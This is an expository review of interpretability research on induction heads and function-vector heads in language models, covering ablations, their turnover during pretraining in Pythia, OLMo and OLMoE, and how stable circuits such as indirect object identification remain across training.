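Here $f(\cdot)[y]$ is the probability the model assigns to the correct answer $y$. If the replacement raises this probability from 5 to 8 per cent, the head scores 0.03 on that prompt. A head's final score is the average of these scores over many prompts and tasks.

To build the function vector for a task, Yin and Steinhardt summed the average outputs of the 2 per cent of heads with the highest scores. They added this vector to the residual stream a third of the way through the model. This recovered most of the accuracy lost to shuffling in most models, but not in Pythia 2.8B.

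Todd and colleagues concluded that a function vector is a reference to a function, rather than a blend of likely answer words or a fixed offset between word vectors. Adding the vector to the late layers has almost no effect, which fits their conclusion because the model needs enough remaining layers to carry out the function.

### Removing heads from 12 finished models

Yin and Steinhardt studied seven Pythia models (70 million to 6.9 billion parameters), four GPT-2 models (117 million to 1.6 billion) and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. In each model, they classified the 2 per cent of heads with the highest induction scores as induction heads, and the 2 per cent with the highest function-vector scores as function-vector heads. They measured induction by prefix matching on a repeated sequence of 50 random tokens.

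The two groups shared no heads in seven of the models, and 5 to 15 per cent in the other five. But each group was only 2 per cent of a model's heads, which is about 20 heads in the largest models and a single head in the smallest, which has 48. Function-vector heads were on average slightly deeper in the network. The two scores were still correlated. In most models, the function-vector heads ranked at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the induction heads ranked about as high for function vectors.

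This correlation makes simple ablations misleading. Yin and Steinhardt removed between 1 and 20 per cent of the heads by replacing each one's output with its average, then tested few-shot accuracy on 19 tasks they had not used to score the heads. Removing function-vector heads lowered accuracy the most, but removing induction heads also lowered it more than removing random heads. However, removing the top 10 per cent of induction heads also removes many function-vector heads, because that group includes heads at the 92nd percentile for induction.

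They therefore repeated the test, sparing the top 2 per cent of function-vector heads when they removed induction heads, and the top 2 per cent of induction heads when they removed function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads then reduced few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still reduced it substantially. The paper plots these accuracies as curves without exact values, so comparison with random heads is the best way to judge the size of the effect.

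In the 70-million-parameter Pythia, the two kinds of head contributed about equally to few-shot accuracy, and the gap widened as models grew. The measure of in-context learning mattered even more than model size. Olsson and colleagues had measured the fall in loss between the 50th and the 500th token. On that measure, induction heads had the larger effect in models above 345 million parameters, though their lead shrank with size. Yin and Steinhardt consider this difference in measures the main reason their conclusion differs from earlier ones.

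### The same heads earlier in training

Yin and Steinhardt examined eight checkpoints from each of the seven Pythia models to see how the two kinds of head develop. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Induction scores rose sharply and then levelled off or fell slightly, while function-vector scores rose gradually until the end of training.

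Many of the heads that finished as strong function-vector heads had early induction scores as high as those of dedicated induction heads. Their induction scores then fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt do not give a count; they write "many" in the abstract and "some" in their table of findings. They note that other function-vector heads had low induction scores throughout. Because they traced back from the heads that were strong at the end, their analysis does not show what share of the early induction heads became function-vector heads and what share faded.

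They found no head that went the other way, from a high function-vector score to a final role as an induction head. The timing makes this less surprising. Induction heads had been in place for about 15,000 steps before function-vector heads appeared, so a head could only have made the reverse change by losing its function-vector role later, while function-vector scores were generally rising. With eight checkpoints, they could also have missed a head that held the role briefly.

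### A stepping stone or a second job

Yin and Steinhardt offer two conjectures and favour the one that induction heads are an early version of function-vector heads. On this view, the model learns induction first because it is simpler, and further training then turns the mechanism in some heads into one that works better for few-shot tasks, replacing the original. This explains why induction appears first and why some heads' induction scores later fall, but not why some function-vector heads never had high induction scores.

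The alternative is that function-vector heads combine induction with another mechanism. A head that seems to switch from induction to the function-vector role would then be doing both, and its induction score would fall because its attention also serves the other mechanism. Yin and Steinhardt object that few-shot accuracy also falls when they remove function-vector heads without significant induction scores. If the combination were essential, removing those heads should have less effect.

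This objection is weaker than it looks because the exclusion spared only the top 2 per cent of heads by induction score, while function-vector heads typically rank at the 90th to 95th percentile. Most of the heads that Yin and Steinhardt removed could therefore still have had fairly high induction scores, as the second conjecture predicts for a head that performs two functions. A better test, which they suggest, would be to restrict induction during training and see whether function-vector heads still form.

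Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model with Pythia's settings but ignored the loss on any token that completed a pair already seen in the context. If "A B" had occurred before, the prediction of B after the next A did not count towards the loss. This excluded 31.7 per cent of the tokens. At step 5,000, the model completed repeated random sequences with 13.3 per cent accuracy, compared with 93.7 per cent for an ordinary model. A control model, trained with the same number of tokens excluded at random, reached 93.5 per cent, so the drop in copying came from which tokens were excluded rather than how many.

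The model still learned from examples. Şahin and colleagues tested it on 34 tasks that require something other than copying, such as naming a country's capital, with five examples in each prompt. It averaged 19.5 per cent, compared with 20.6 per cent for the ordinary model. Function-vector heads still formed, and ablating them reduced performance on these tasks. Only one of the model's 128 heads ever scored above 80 per cent on prefix matching, compared with 12 in the ordinary model.

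Function-vector heads can therefore form without a phase of strong copying. Some heads may still go through that phase in ordinary training. Weak prefix matching survived even here, so the result does not show that function-vector heads can form with no induction at all. Training also stopped at step 19,900, not long after the point where Yin and Steinhardt first saw function-vector heads, and a longer run might have revealed a drawback.

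Another result from the same experiments suggests a third explanation. Şahin and colleagues took the output of an early layer that contained previous-token heads, at step 5,000 of ordinary training, and inserted it into the untrained model. The highest prefix-matching score among the untrained heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122, and the three heads that responded most were among the top five at the end of training. The random starting weights of these heads already favoured prefix matching. Perhaps some heads start with weights that suit both induction and the function-vector role, and learn induction first because it is easier, not because it helps them learn the other role. This is speculative, but it would produce the same rising and falling curves that we would see if induction were a stepping stone.

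### What a falling induction score shows

All of these explanations assume that the scores accurately measure what the heads do. But the induction score measures only where a head attends in random text, so it falls whenever the head attends elsewhere, regardless of what the head does there. A high score doesn't guarantee copying either. In the model trained without a reward for copying, six of the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores made the correct token less likely.

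A head can also keep matching and copying in a way that the score does not capture. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes token-level induction, which copies one token at a time, from concept-level induction, which copies whole words or names. For example, Llama 2 splits "windowpane" into "window", "p" and "ane". When the model is about to repeat the word, a token-level head attends to "window", the next token to copy, while a concept-level head attends to "ane", because models tend to gather a word's meaning at its last token.

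To find concept-level heads, Feucht and colleagues ran a model on a prompt in which a multi-token word had appeared earlier and was about to recur. They took each head's output at the position just before the word was due to recur and inserted it into a run without the earlier occurrence. Then they measured the probability of the word's *second* token, one step later. A head that raises this probability must carry information about more than the next token. To find token-level heads, they used random tokens and measured the probability of the next one. The top heads on the two scores hardly overlapped.

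In Llama 2, ablating concept-level heads made the model worse at translating and at producing synonyms and antonyms, but left literal copying intact. Ablating token-level heads destroyed its ability to copy nonsense, but it could still translate. With 32 token-level heads ablated, it paraphrased sentences that it would otherwise have copied exactly. After the same ablation, Llama 3 rewrote a Python loop as a more compact, equivalent expression.

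A head might move from token-level to concept-level induction during training. It would still find the earlier passage and copy from it, but its score on random tokens would drop, because random tokens contain no words to copy as a unit. Feucht and colleagues saw signs of this in OLMo-2-7B, where some of the top concept-level heads had high token-copying scores earlier in training. The pattern was less clear in Pythia 6.9B, the only model in which both research groups followed heads through training. The best evidence for this alternative therefore comes from OLMo-2-7B, whose training Yin and Steinhardt did not examine.

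Concept-level induction is also unlikely to fully explain function-vector heads. The two are related, since in each of the two Llama models the same head scored highest for both, and the scores were weakly correlated in all four models that Feucht and colleagues tested. But the heads had different effects on translation. When the researchers moved the outputs of concept-level heads from a Spanish-to-Italian prompt into a Japanese-to-Chinese one, the word changed but the task didn't, and Llama 2 produced the word from the Spanish prompt in Chinese. When they moved the outputs of function-vector heads from a French-to-English prompt into a German-to-Russian one, the task changed instead, and the model translated the German word into English.

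Whether function-vector heads still do induction depends partly on how induction is defined. Feucht and colleagues cite other work from 2025 that calls them "symbolic induction heads", on the grounds that they match patterns among abstract variables rather than particular tokens. By that definition, a head could become more abstract and still do induction.

The rising function-vector score also needs careful interpretation, because it measures the head's effect on the model's answer, which depends on later layers. A head might already encode the task at step 4,000 but score close to zero because later layers cannot yet use its output. Its score could then rise as those layers learn to use it, without any change in the head.

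The scores show that certain heads stopped attending to the next token in repeated random sequences, and that replacing their output had a larger effect on few-shot answers after the change. They don't show that the heads stopped copying. To test that, a researcher would have to ablate each head on repeated text at checkpoints before and after the change. Measuring the head's attention to the last tokens of words at both checkpoints would show whether it had moved to copying concepts.

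### Which heads drive few-shot learning

Crosbie and Shutova (2025) reached the opposite conclusion about fully trained models in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*. They ablated a small share of the induction heads in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. Performance on abstract pattern recognition fell by up to about 32 per cent, to nearly random. On language tasks, the ablated models did little better with examples in the prompt than without them.

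Yin and Steinhardt attribute results like these to heads that also score highly for function vectors, which earlier ablations had not spared. Their own ablation spares these heads, but this also preserves any induction the heads perform. It therefore shows how little few-shot learning depends on heads that do induction without much function-vector activity, and may understate how much few-shot learning depends on induction. Crosbie and Shutova also used attention knockout, which is less open to the objection about overlap because it blocks a particular attention pattern instead of removing the whole head.

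The choice of tasks probably explains part of the disagreement. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) builds on a division of few-shot learning into recognising which answers are possible and learning which input goes with which answer. Copying can help with the first part whenever the correct answer also appears in one of the examples. When Şahin and colleagues excluded examples with the same answer as the question, their ordinary model's average over the 34 tasks fell from 20.6 to 15.1 per cent, while the model with little copying ability scored 22.1 per cent. On three tasks that involve whole sentences, the ordinary model fell from 39.2 to 4.7 per cent. A function-vector score is less sensitive to this help, because the shuffled prompts still contain the possible answers and lack only the correct pairing of inputs with answers.

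The most recent replication supports Yin and Steinhardt's ranking. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) repeated the ablations with exclusions on three models, each based on the same 3-billion-parameter design and trained on the same 100 billion tokens. One was an ordinary transformer, and another grew from four layers to 36 as the researchers repeatedly duplicated blocks of layers. The third passed its input through one block of layers twice. In all three, removing function-vector heads hurt few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did, while removing induction heads reduced the improvement in loss between early and late tokens more. But when the researchers removed larger shares of the induction heads, few-shot performance fell further in the grown and looped models than in the ordinary one. How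 much a model relies on induction therefore depends on how it is built, even when size and data are similar.

Function-vector heads again emerged later than induction heads. In the grown model, though, early induction heads often kept their role. Ten of its 12 strongest final induction heads descended, through layer copying, from two heads that already did induction in the original four-layer network. Early induction heads can therefore become function-vector heads, but some keep doing induction until training ends.

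The claim that induction heads explain few-shot learning best fits small models, such as the smallest Pythia. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) confirms that the strongest induction head contributes to copying in three small models, but finds weak or insignificant effects in the GPT-2 family. These results concern copying, whereas the dispute is about few-shot learning.

The older claim may also be more accurate for early checkpoints than for late ones. In the Pythia models, few-shot accuracy began to rise around when induction heads appeared, long before function-vector heads did, so induction could have produced the first gains. Yin and Steinhardt's ablations cannot confirm this because they were done on finished models. Şahin and colleagues' experiment without a reward for copying gives a reason for doubt, at least for tasks whose answers are not in the prompt. When they excluded examples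 with the same answer as the question, the two models began to improve at similar points in training, even though one could barely copy.

The same experiment also showed that most of the sudden jump in in-context learning during the phase change came from tokens that a model can predict by copying, which make up nearly a third of the training text. Şahin and colleagues recomputed the score that Olsson and colleagues had used, but only on texts in which copying could predict neither of the two tokens that the score compares. On these texts, the ordinary model showed no sudden jump.

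## Induction heads replaced during the pretraining of three 1-billion-parameter models

Yin and Steinhardt's results don't show how many of the early induction heads lasted. Xu measured this directly in three language models by screening every head again at each checkpoint, with up to ten checkpoints per model. All three models had induction heads from early in training, but in two of them most of the first ones were no longer induction heads by the end.

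### Screening every head at every checkpoint

Pythia 1B has 16 layers with eight attention heads each and was trained on 300 billion tokens. OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B, both from the Allen Institute for AI, have 16 layers with 16 heads each. OLMo was trained on about 3 trillion tokens and OLMoE on about 5 trillion. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model whose MLP layers each consist of 64 smaller networks. Only eight of these process each token, so the model uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters at a time.

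Xu's test consists of 2,000 sequences of 256 random tokens. In each sequence, a pair A B appears once and the last token is a second A, so the model should predict B. Xu drew A and B from about 9,900 possible tokens, so a random guess would be right about once in 10,000 tries. At the final A, Xu measured how much attention each head gave to the position of B. Xu counted a head as an induction head if that position received at least 50 times the attention it would get if the head attended equally to every position.

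The cut-off of 50 comes from an experiment on the smaller Pythia 410M, which Xu describes in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*. Ablating every head above the cut-off reduced that model's accuracy on the test to zero. At the end of training, three heads in Pythia 1B, three in OLMo and four in OLMoE exceed the same cut-off, and ablating them eliminates between 94 and 100 per cent of each model's accuracy.

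However, the finished models have little accuracy to eliminate, scoring 4.05 per cent (Pythia), 1.00 per cent (OLMo) and 4.80 per cent (OLMoE). Their scores are low mostly because the test is hard, as the pair occurs only once in otherwise unstructured text. By comparison, the ordinary model that Şahin and colleagues trained with Pythia's settings reached 93.7 per cent on random sequences that repeat in full.

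Xu also measured how much Pythia's heads attend to a randomly chosen position, to check whether a score of 50 means the same thing early and late in training. At each of five checkpoints, 99 per cent of these readings were below about 2. Between 20 and 43 heads had induction scores above this noise level, so the 50-fold list includes only the strongest of them.

### Heads that leave and heads that arrive

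Xu compared the final list with the list from the first checkpoint at which any head passed the screen, which was at about 6 billion tokens in Pythia and 10 billion in OLMo. In OLMoE, heads already passed at the earliest public checkpoint, at 20 billion tokens, so they may have formed sooner. The Jaccard overlap between the first and final lists is 0.33 for both Pythia and OLMo and 0.29 for OLMoE. The overlap stays between 0.2 and 0.5 for cut-offs from 30 to 100.

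The table shows what happened to some of the heads. L7·H15 means head 15 in layer 7, with both numbers counted from zero.

| Model | Head | Selectivity at first | Selectivity at the end | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | L4·H4 | 172 | 182 | stays |
| Pythia | L5·H7 | 164 | about 50 | drops out, becomes a sink |
| Pythia | L7·H0 | below the cut-off | 113 | joins |
| OLMo | L12·H8 | 1 | 56 | joins |
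| OLMoE | L7·H15 | 165 | 3 | drops out, becomes a duplicate-token head |
| OLMoE | L6·H1 | 156 | 1 | drops out, becomes a duplicate-token head |
| OLMoE | L10·H2 | 59 | 20 | drops out, becomes a sink |
| OLMoE | L9·H8 | 25 | 165 | joins |

L7·H15 and L6·H1 were OLMoE's two most selective induction heads at 20 billion tokens. By the end, each put only about 1 per cent of its attention on the position of B, so their disappearance from the list does not depend on where Xu set the cut-off. L5·H7 is a less clear case. It started nearly as selective as Pythia's leading head and lost more than two-thirds of its selectivity, but it finished close to the cut-off and still put roughly a sixth or more of its attention on B. L4·H4 was on Pythia's list from the first checkpoint to the last, and its selectivity never fell below 148.

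### Recall and precision

OLMo's overlap is 0.33 because its first list contained one head and its final list contains that head and two others. Pythia has the same overlap, but its list changed in a different way, which we can reconstruct from two figures that Xu reports.

Let $E$ be the early list and $F$ the final one. Recall is the share of the final heads that were already on the early list, and precision is the share of the early heads that are still on the final list. Pythia's final list has three heads, and Xu gives a recall of 67 per cent at 6 billion tokens, so two heads are on both lists. The overlap of one third then determines the size of the early list:

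$$|E \cup F| = \frac{|E \cap F|}{J} = \frac{2}{1/3} = 6, \qquad |E| = 6 - 3 + 2 = 5$$

Pythia therefore had five induction heads at first, of which two lasted, a precision of 40 per cent. These figures are a reconstruction, but they agree with other data in the paper. Xu's milestones show at least five heads above the cut-off at 6 billion tokens, and the ablation experiments involve three heads that dropped out, which with the two that lasted makes five. L7·H0 was the only final head not among the original five, so the two that lasted must be L4·H4 and L7·H1. The circuit lost three heads and gained one, shrinking from five to three.

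The same arithmetic works for OLMoE. An overlap of 0.29 is two sevenths, and the final list has four heads. The first list therefore had five heads and shared two with the final one. Recall is 50 per cent and precision is again 40 per cent. Xu names three heads that left, which matches this calculation.

Because the screen finds two-thirds of the final heads within the first 0.3 to 2 per cent of training, Xu concludes that a researcher looking for the induction circuit does not need the finished model. But in Pythia, three of the five heads listed at 6 billion tokens later left the list, and a researcher could not have told from that list which three would leave.

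The dates are less certain than the overlaps. The recall figures show that one of Pythia's final heads had passed the screen by 0.5 billion tokens, but Xu puts the first pass at about 6 billion. The figures also show two of OLMo's three final heads in place at 10 billion tokens, which would make the overlap 0.67. The reported overlap of 0.33 fits the single head they show at 2 billion tokens.

OLMo may even be evidence for stability. In the finished model, ablating only L2·H11 and L4·H12 lowers accuracy from 1.00 to 0.05 per cent, and also ablating other heads with selectivities down to 10 lowers it no further. The late arrival, L12·H8, makes no measurable difference. If it was the last of the three to qualify, as its final score of 56 suggests, the two heads that affect accuracy were both in place after 0.3 per cent of training and stayed there. However, the intact model gets only 20 of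 2,000 sequences right, so the test could hardly detect a small contribution from another head.

### Removing the same heads early and late

A head can lose the induction pattern and still contribute to induction in another way. To test for this, Xu zeroed the outputs of the heads that had dropped out, both at the checkpoint where the circuit first appeared and at the final checkpoint. At the final checkpoint, Xu compared each result with the effect of zeroing four to eight sets of randomly chosen heads from the same layers. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

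| Heads removed | At first | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia: the three that became sinks | −10.2 | +0.3 |
| Pythia: the final three | not reported | −3.8 |
| OLMoE: those that dropped out | −10.3 | −4.0 |
| OLMoE: L6·H1 alone, now a duplicate-token head | not reported | −3.1 |
| OLMoE: L10·H2 alone, now a sink | not reported | −0.3 |
| OLMoE: those that joined late | −1.7 | −4.3 |
| OLMoE: L3·H15 alone, always a duplicate-token head | not reported | −3.2 |

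Pythia's three heads contributed to its performance at first but had no detectable effect by the end of pretraining. Removing them at that point produced a change of +0.3 points, which is within the range for random heads from the same layers. Removing L10·H2, the OLMoE head that became a sink, also had almost no effect. Removing L6·H1 eliminated 3.1 of OLMoE's 4.8 points, even though the head's induction selectivity had fallen from 156 to 1. That loss is 5.5 standard deviations worse than the average for random heads.

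Xu concludes that what a head becomes determines whether it still matters. OLMoE provides the best evidence because both outcomes occur within one model, so the difference can't be due to architecture or data. The evidence for L7·H15 is weaker than for L6·H1, since Xu reports its effect only as part of the group. Xu found a loss of 4.0 points for the whole group and 3.1 for L6·H1 alone, which leaves little to attribute to L7·H15, although the effects of several heads need not add up.

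The heads that joined OLMoE's list late were already contributing a little at 20 billion tokens, when L9·H8 had a selectivity of 25. The replacement was therefore more gradual than it appears from the lists.

Xu describes the induction capability as stable while its implementation changes, but on this test the capability also became weaker. Early in training, removing three heads lowered Pythia's accuracy by 10.2 points, so its accuracy must have been at least 10.2 per cent, whereas the finished model scores 4.05. OLMoE's accuracy also fell by more than half. L4·H4 attends to B as strongly as before, so Pythia still finds the right position but ranks B first less often. Perhaps a better-trained model gives less weight to a single coincidence in random text.

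### What the attention screen misses

The induction screen would mislead someone who used it to choose which heads to monitor. At 6 billion tokens, it correctly lists three Pythia heads whose removal lowered accuracy by at least 10 points, but those heads later lose their role, so the list would go out of date. In the finished OLMoE, it misses L6·H1 and L3·H15, although removing either one eliminates about two-thirds of the accuracy. L3·H15 did not pass the screen at any checkpoint.

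Previous-token heads are missing from the list too, but they are easy to find with a separate screen for their attention pattern. When Xu removed the eight or nine strongest from each finished model, accuracy fell to zero in Pythia and OLMo and to 0.30 per cent in OLMoE.

The importance of duplicate-token heads is harder to explain. Xu regards attending to the earlier A as the first step of induction, but in the standard circuit the induction head needs only the information written by a previous-token head. Only the pointer-arithmetic version needs a duplicate-token head. Since OLMoE depends on both kinds of head, it may use both mechanisms. Alternatively, the duplicate-token heads may only signal that a token has recurred, making the model more likely to copy.

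If OLMoE at first relied on the standard mechanism and added pointer arithmetic when L6·H1 changed its role, then its algorithm changed as well as its heads. If it used both from the start, only the heads changed. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) reports the latter pattern for circuits behind other tasks in Pythia models. Ablation alone can't distinguish these possibilities, but path patching from L6·H1 to a later induction head such as L9·H8, at both checkpoints, could.

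The mismatch between attention patterns and causal effects also appears in tasks other than induction. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, applied the same method in the same three models to four tasks more complicated than induction, including working out which of two names completes a sentence. The method worked in each model family but identified different circuits, so knowing which pattern matters in one model is a poor guide to which matters in another.

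### Attention sinks as a destination

An attention sink adds nearly the same vector to the residual stream regardless of the text, so it contributes little information. Sinks become very common during pretraining. In Pythia, the share of heads that Xu classifies as sinks rose from 10.9 per cent at 6 billion tokens to 57.8 per cent at the end, and in OLMoE it rose from 3.5 to 75.8 per cent. In OLMo, it jumped from 7.4 per cent at 117 billion tokens to 70.3 per cent at the next checkpoint, 264 billion.

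Sinks first appeared in the middle of each network and spread outwards, but never reached the two lowest layers. The induction heads also sit mostly in the middle layers. Of the eight heads in layer 5 of Pythia, which include L5·H7, none were sinks at 6 billion tokens, three were at 21 billion and seven were at the end. Because most heads in that layer became sinks, the change in L5·H7 needs no explanation specific to induction.

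Induction heads can survive the spread of sinks. OLMo's first induction head was still classed as one at the end, even though the share of heads that were sinks had risen from about zero to 80.9 per cent. In all three models, every head that became a sink remained one. In contrast, heads both gained and lost more specialised patterns, most of all in OLMoE. There, 22 of the 37 heads that at first attended mainly to their own position had stopped doing so by the end, while 29 others had started.

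The evidence that Pythia's three heads retired comes from the ablation, because the label "sink" doesn't prove that a head has retired. Xu classifies each head by its strongest pattern, so a sink can still do something else. All eight heads in layer 4 of the finished Pythia count as sinks, including L4·H4, the model's strongest induction head. In Pythia 410M, removing a single head with a first-token selectivity of 287 and an induction selectivity of 124 halved accuracy on the induction test.

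Even that evidence concerns only induction. Xu screened heads for six attention patterns but did not test for function-vector heads. The test uses random tokens, which demonstrate no task, so a head that had come to encode tasks might be inactive and attend to the first token. In the same model family, Yin and Steinhardt saw induction scores fall as function-vector scores rose, and some of their heads could be ones that Xu counts as retired. Measuring the function-vector score of L5·H7 would be a simple way to check.

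A head that dropped out might also still serve as a backup. Removing the three that dropped out in Pythia changes almost nothing when all the other heads are in place. But removing the final three leaves an accuracy of 0.25 per cent, and also removing the three heads with selectivities between 30 and 50 reduces it to 0.05 per cent. Xu describes these extra heads as combining induction with attention to the first token. L5·H7, which finished near 50, is probably one of them. This further drop is only four sequences out of 2,000, but it appears only after the main heads are removed.

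### How far the evidence goes

The turnover study is a single-author preprint, and we know of no independent replication. It covers one training run of each model. Xu's six small models used different heads for the same task, so another run of Pythia 1B would probably lose and gain different heads, and perhaps a different number. Induction heads became duplicate-token heads only in OLMoE. All of the Pythia heads that dropped out became sinks, and no induction head in OLMo clearly lost its role. We therefore can't tell whether the change to duplicate-token heads depends on the mixture-of-experts design, the training data or chance.

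The checkpoints are also sparse. Xu's Pythia series has none between 1.1 and 6.3 billion tokens, when the induction circuit forms, and none between 80 and 300 billion. The analysis would miss a head that did induction only between two checkpoints. Pythia's developers released 154 checkpoints for each model size, so anyone could fill these gaps without training a new model.

The low accuracy of the finished models makes the ablation results noisy. When Xu tested the method on a larger group of Pythia heads, removing a matching set of randomly chosen heads raised accuracy from 4.05 to 36.05 per cent. Removing eight other random sets gave accuracies between 0.65 and 28.30 per cent, and Xu could not find the cause. Some heads in these layers evidently suppress copying, at least in combination. The change of +0.3 points for Pythia's three retired heads could therefore hide opposing effects, and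 removing those heads one at a time would be a useful check.

Accuracy is also a crude measure here because it counts only whether B is the model's first choice. Removing a head could make B much less likely in most of the 2,000 sequences without changing accuracy, since the model already gets about 96 per cent of them wrong. Measuring the change in B's logit would use all the sequences.

Some evidence suggests that the test identifies heads that matter outside random text. Xu removed OLMoE's four final induction heads and tested the model on ordinary web pages, at positions where the next token had already appeared. Accuracy fell 7.5 times as much as when Xu removed random heads from the same layers. Xu did this only for the finished model, so we don't know whether the early heads served the same function on ordinary text.

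Induction heads can also persist. Xu followed a GPT-2-style model with 124 million parameters as its training switched from one dataset to another. The same five heads passed the 50-fold screen before the switch and 8,000 steps later, an overlap of 1.00. However, both datasets were English web text, and the second phase lasted only about half a billion tokens, whereas the turnover in Pythia took place over nearly 300 billion. The result shows that a moderate change of data can leave an established circuit intact in the short term.

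A study of even smaller models also found stable heads. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) retrained four Pythia models with 14 million to 160 million parameters to find out which training texts produce induction heads. They estimated how much each text strengthened a given head, then deleted or repeated the most influential texts. In the 14-million-parameter model, no head's induction score changed by more than about 0.1, and the induction heads kept their role. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head's score fell by 0.26 while others grew stronger, and Chen and colleagues suggest that it had "handed off" its role.

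The stable case is consistent with Xu's findings. The longest run that Chen and colleagues show for the 14-million-parameter model ends at step 3,000, whereas Pythia's normal training lasts 143,000 steps. Xu compiled the first list for Pythia 1B at that same point, about 6.3 billion tokens, so the run covers none of the period in which the larger model's heads changed. The small model also has only 24 attention heads, compared with 144 in the 160-million-parameter model, so fewer could take over. A proper comparison of the sizes would require following the small model to the end of training.

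Chen and colleagues also report a result that may help explain why heads are replaceable. The texts that most strengthened one induction head, many of them repetitive fragments of code or markup, affected other induction heads about ten times as strongly as non-induction heads. Training on such texts strengthens copying no matter which head does it, so if one head drifts towards another role, the same data can strengthen a substitute.

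## Circuits whose parts change while the behaviour stays the same

If one head takes over another's work and does it in the same way, an explanation of how the model works needs little change beyond the name of the head. The turnover of induction heads in billion-parameter models would then matter much less than it seems to. Researchers have to check separately, at many checkpoints, whether the algorithm stays the same. Tigges and colleagues did this in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* for a larger circuit that includes induction heads.

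### How a model picks the right name

In the indirect object identification task, the model should continue "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The usual measure of success is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". *Interpretability in the Wild* describes the three-step circuit that GPT-2 small uses for this task, and Tigges and colleagues found a similar circuit in the fully trained Pythia models.

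1. Induction heads and duplicate-token heads register that the second "John" is a repeat. A duplicate-token head attends from it to the first "John", and an induction head attends to the word after the first "John", which is "and". The model has no use for "and" as a prediction here, but the match itself carries the information that this name has occurred before.
2. S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) carry this information to the end of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction.
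3. Name-mover heads attend from the end of the prompt to a name and copy it. The output of the S-inhibition heads turns their attention away from "John", so they copy "Mary". Copy-suppression heads help by lowering the logit of a word that has already appeared and that the model already expects, which in Pythia mainly affects the repeated name.

The circuit varies a little with model size. The 160-million-parameter Pythia uses induction heads but no duplicate-token heads in the first step, while larger models use both. The 70-million-parameter model never learns the task.

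### Measuring each step at every checkpoint

Tigges and colleagues studied circuits for four simple tasks in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, over the full 300 billion tokens of training. Once a model had learned a task, its performance rarely fell much, but the roles of individual heads were less stable. In the 160-million-parameter model, L4·H6 (head 6 in layer 4) became a name-mover head after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion.

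Another task is to complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a plausible end date. This task uses successor heads, which raise the logit of the next item in a series. The same model's main successor head, L5·H9, lost this function towards the end of training, just as L11·H0 became better at it.

To find out whether the algorithm had changed too, the researchers calculated a ratio for each step of the name circuit. At each checkpoint they looked for the heads that did the step's job, using fixed tests. For example, a name-mover head needed a copy score above 10 per cent. This score is the share of cases in which the head, if it attended only to a name, would put that name among the five highest logits. They then used path patching to measure how much every head influenced the next stage, and divided the influence of the heads that had passed the test by the influence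 of all heads:

$$r = \frac{\sum_{h \in C} |e_h|}{\sum_{h} |e_h|}$$

Here $C$ is the set of heads that passed. The effect $e_h$ is the change in the logit difference when the next stage receives what head $h$ computed on a prompt where Mary gives the drink instead of John. The next stage is the S-inhibition heads for the first step, the name-mover heads for the middle step, and the model's output for the last step.

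Suppose two name-mover heads have effects of 2 and 1, and all other heads together have an effect of 1. The name-movers' share of the total effect is then 75 per cent. If the stronger head stops contributing and a new head takes over its effect, the ratio stays at 75 per cent as long as the new head passes the copying test. If the new head fails the test because it works differently, the ratio drops to 25 per cent. The ratio can therefore show that the mechanism has changed, even though it doesn't depend on which particular heads carry it out.

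The researchers tested every checkpoint of the 160-million-parameter model after the circuit had formed, and about a third of the checkpoints of the larger models. The ratios were mostly above 50 per cent, and above 70 per cent for the last step. They did not shift sharply in any model when heads changed function. This is good evidence against a wholesale change of algorithm, and the best reason to think that unstable heads need not be a problem for interpretability.

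### Changes the ratios would miss

Some changes of algorithm would not affect the ratios. The ratio for the first step counts induction heads and duplicate-token heads together, so a model could switch from one type to the other without changing it. Xu saw heads make this switch in OLMoE. The test for this step is also loose, since a head passes with an above-average score for either attention pattern, although the researchers also inspected the heads by hand.

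None of the ratios covers what happens before the first step. An induction head might come to rely on pointer arithmetic instead of a previous-token head without changing its influence on the S-inhibition heads. The ratios can also miss changes in the middle step, where S-inhibition heads can convey which name to avoid or its position in the sentence. A head must convey some information about position to pass the test, but the balance between the two kinds of information could change a great deal without affecting the ratio.

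A ratio of 50 per cent also means that half of a step's influence comes from heads that nobody has classified. These heads could change completely without changing the ratio if their combined influence stayed the same. The results cover 70 prompts of one type, and Tigges and colleagues warn that results may differ on harder tasks, which allow more ways to reach an answer.

### Why a stable list of components proves less

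The researchers also tracked all the heads and MLPs in each circuit. They used the automated method EAP-IG, which estimates from gradients how much each connection matters, and kept the smallest circuit that achieved at least 80 per cent of the model's performance. In larger models, a circuit's components overlapped more from one checkpoint to the next. Each circuit's components grew more similar to its final set as training went on, though some kept entering and leaving. The circuit for choosing between "he" and "she" changed substantially even late in training.

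A high overlap may not mean that the model still does the task in the same way. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) applied EAP-IG to six tasks in five fully trained models from other families. On average, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. The circuits consisted largely of the same MLPs, which the models seem to need for almost everything. A circuit's list of components can therefore stay stable because it contains general-purpose components, even if the few specific to the task have changed.

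The circuit found also depends on the method used to find it. When Li and Subramani looked for the same task's circuit with a second gradient-based method, its Jaccard overlap with the first circuit averaged 0.23. Circuits for two *different* tasks, both found with EAP-IG, overlapped more, with an average of 0.56. Comparisons of component lists from two checkpoints should at least use the same method for both.

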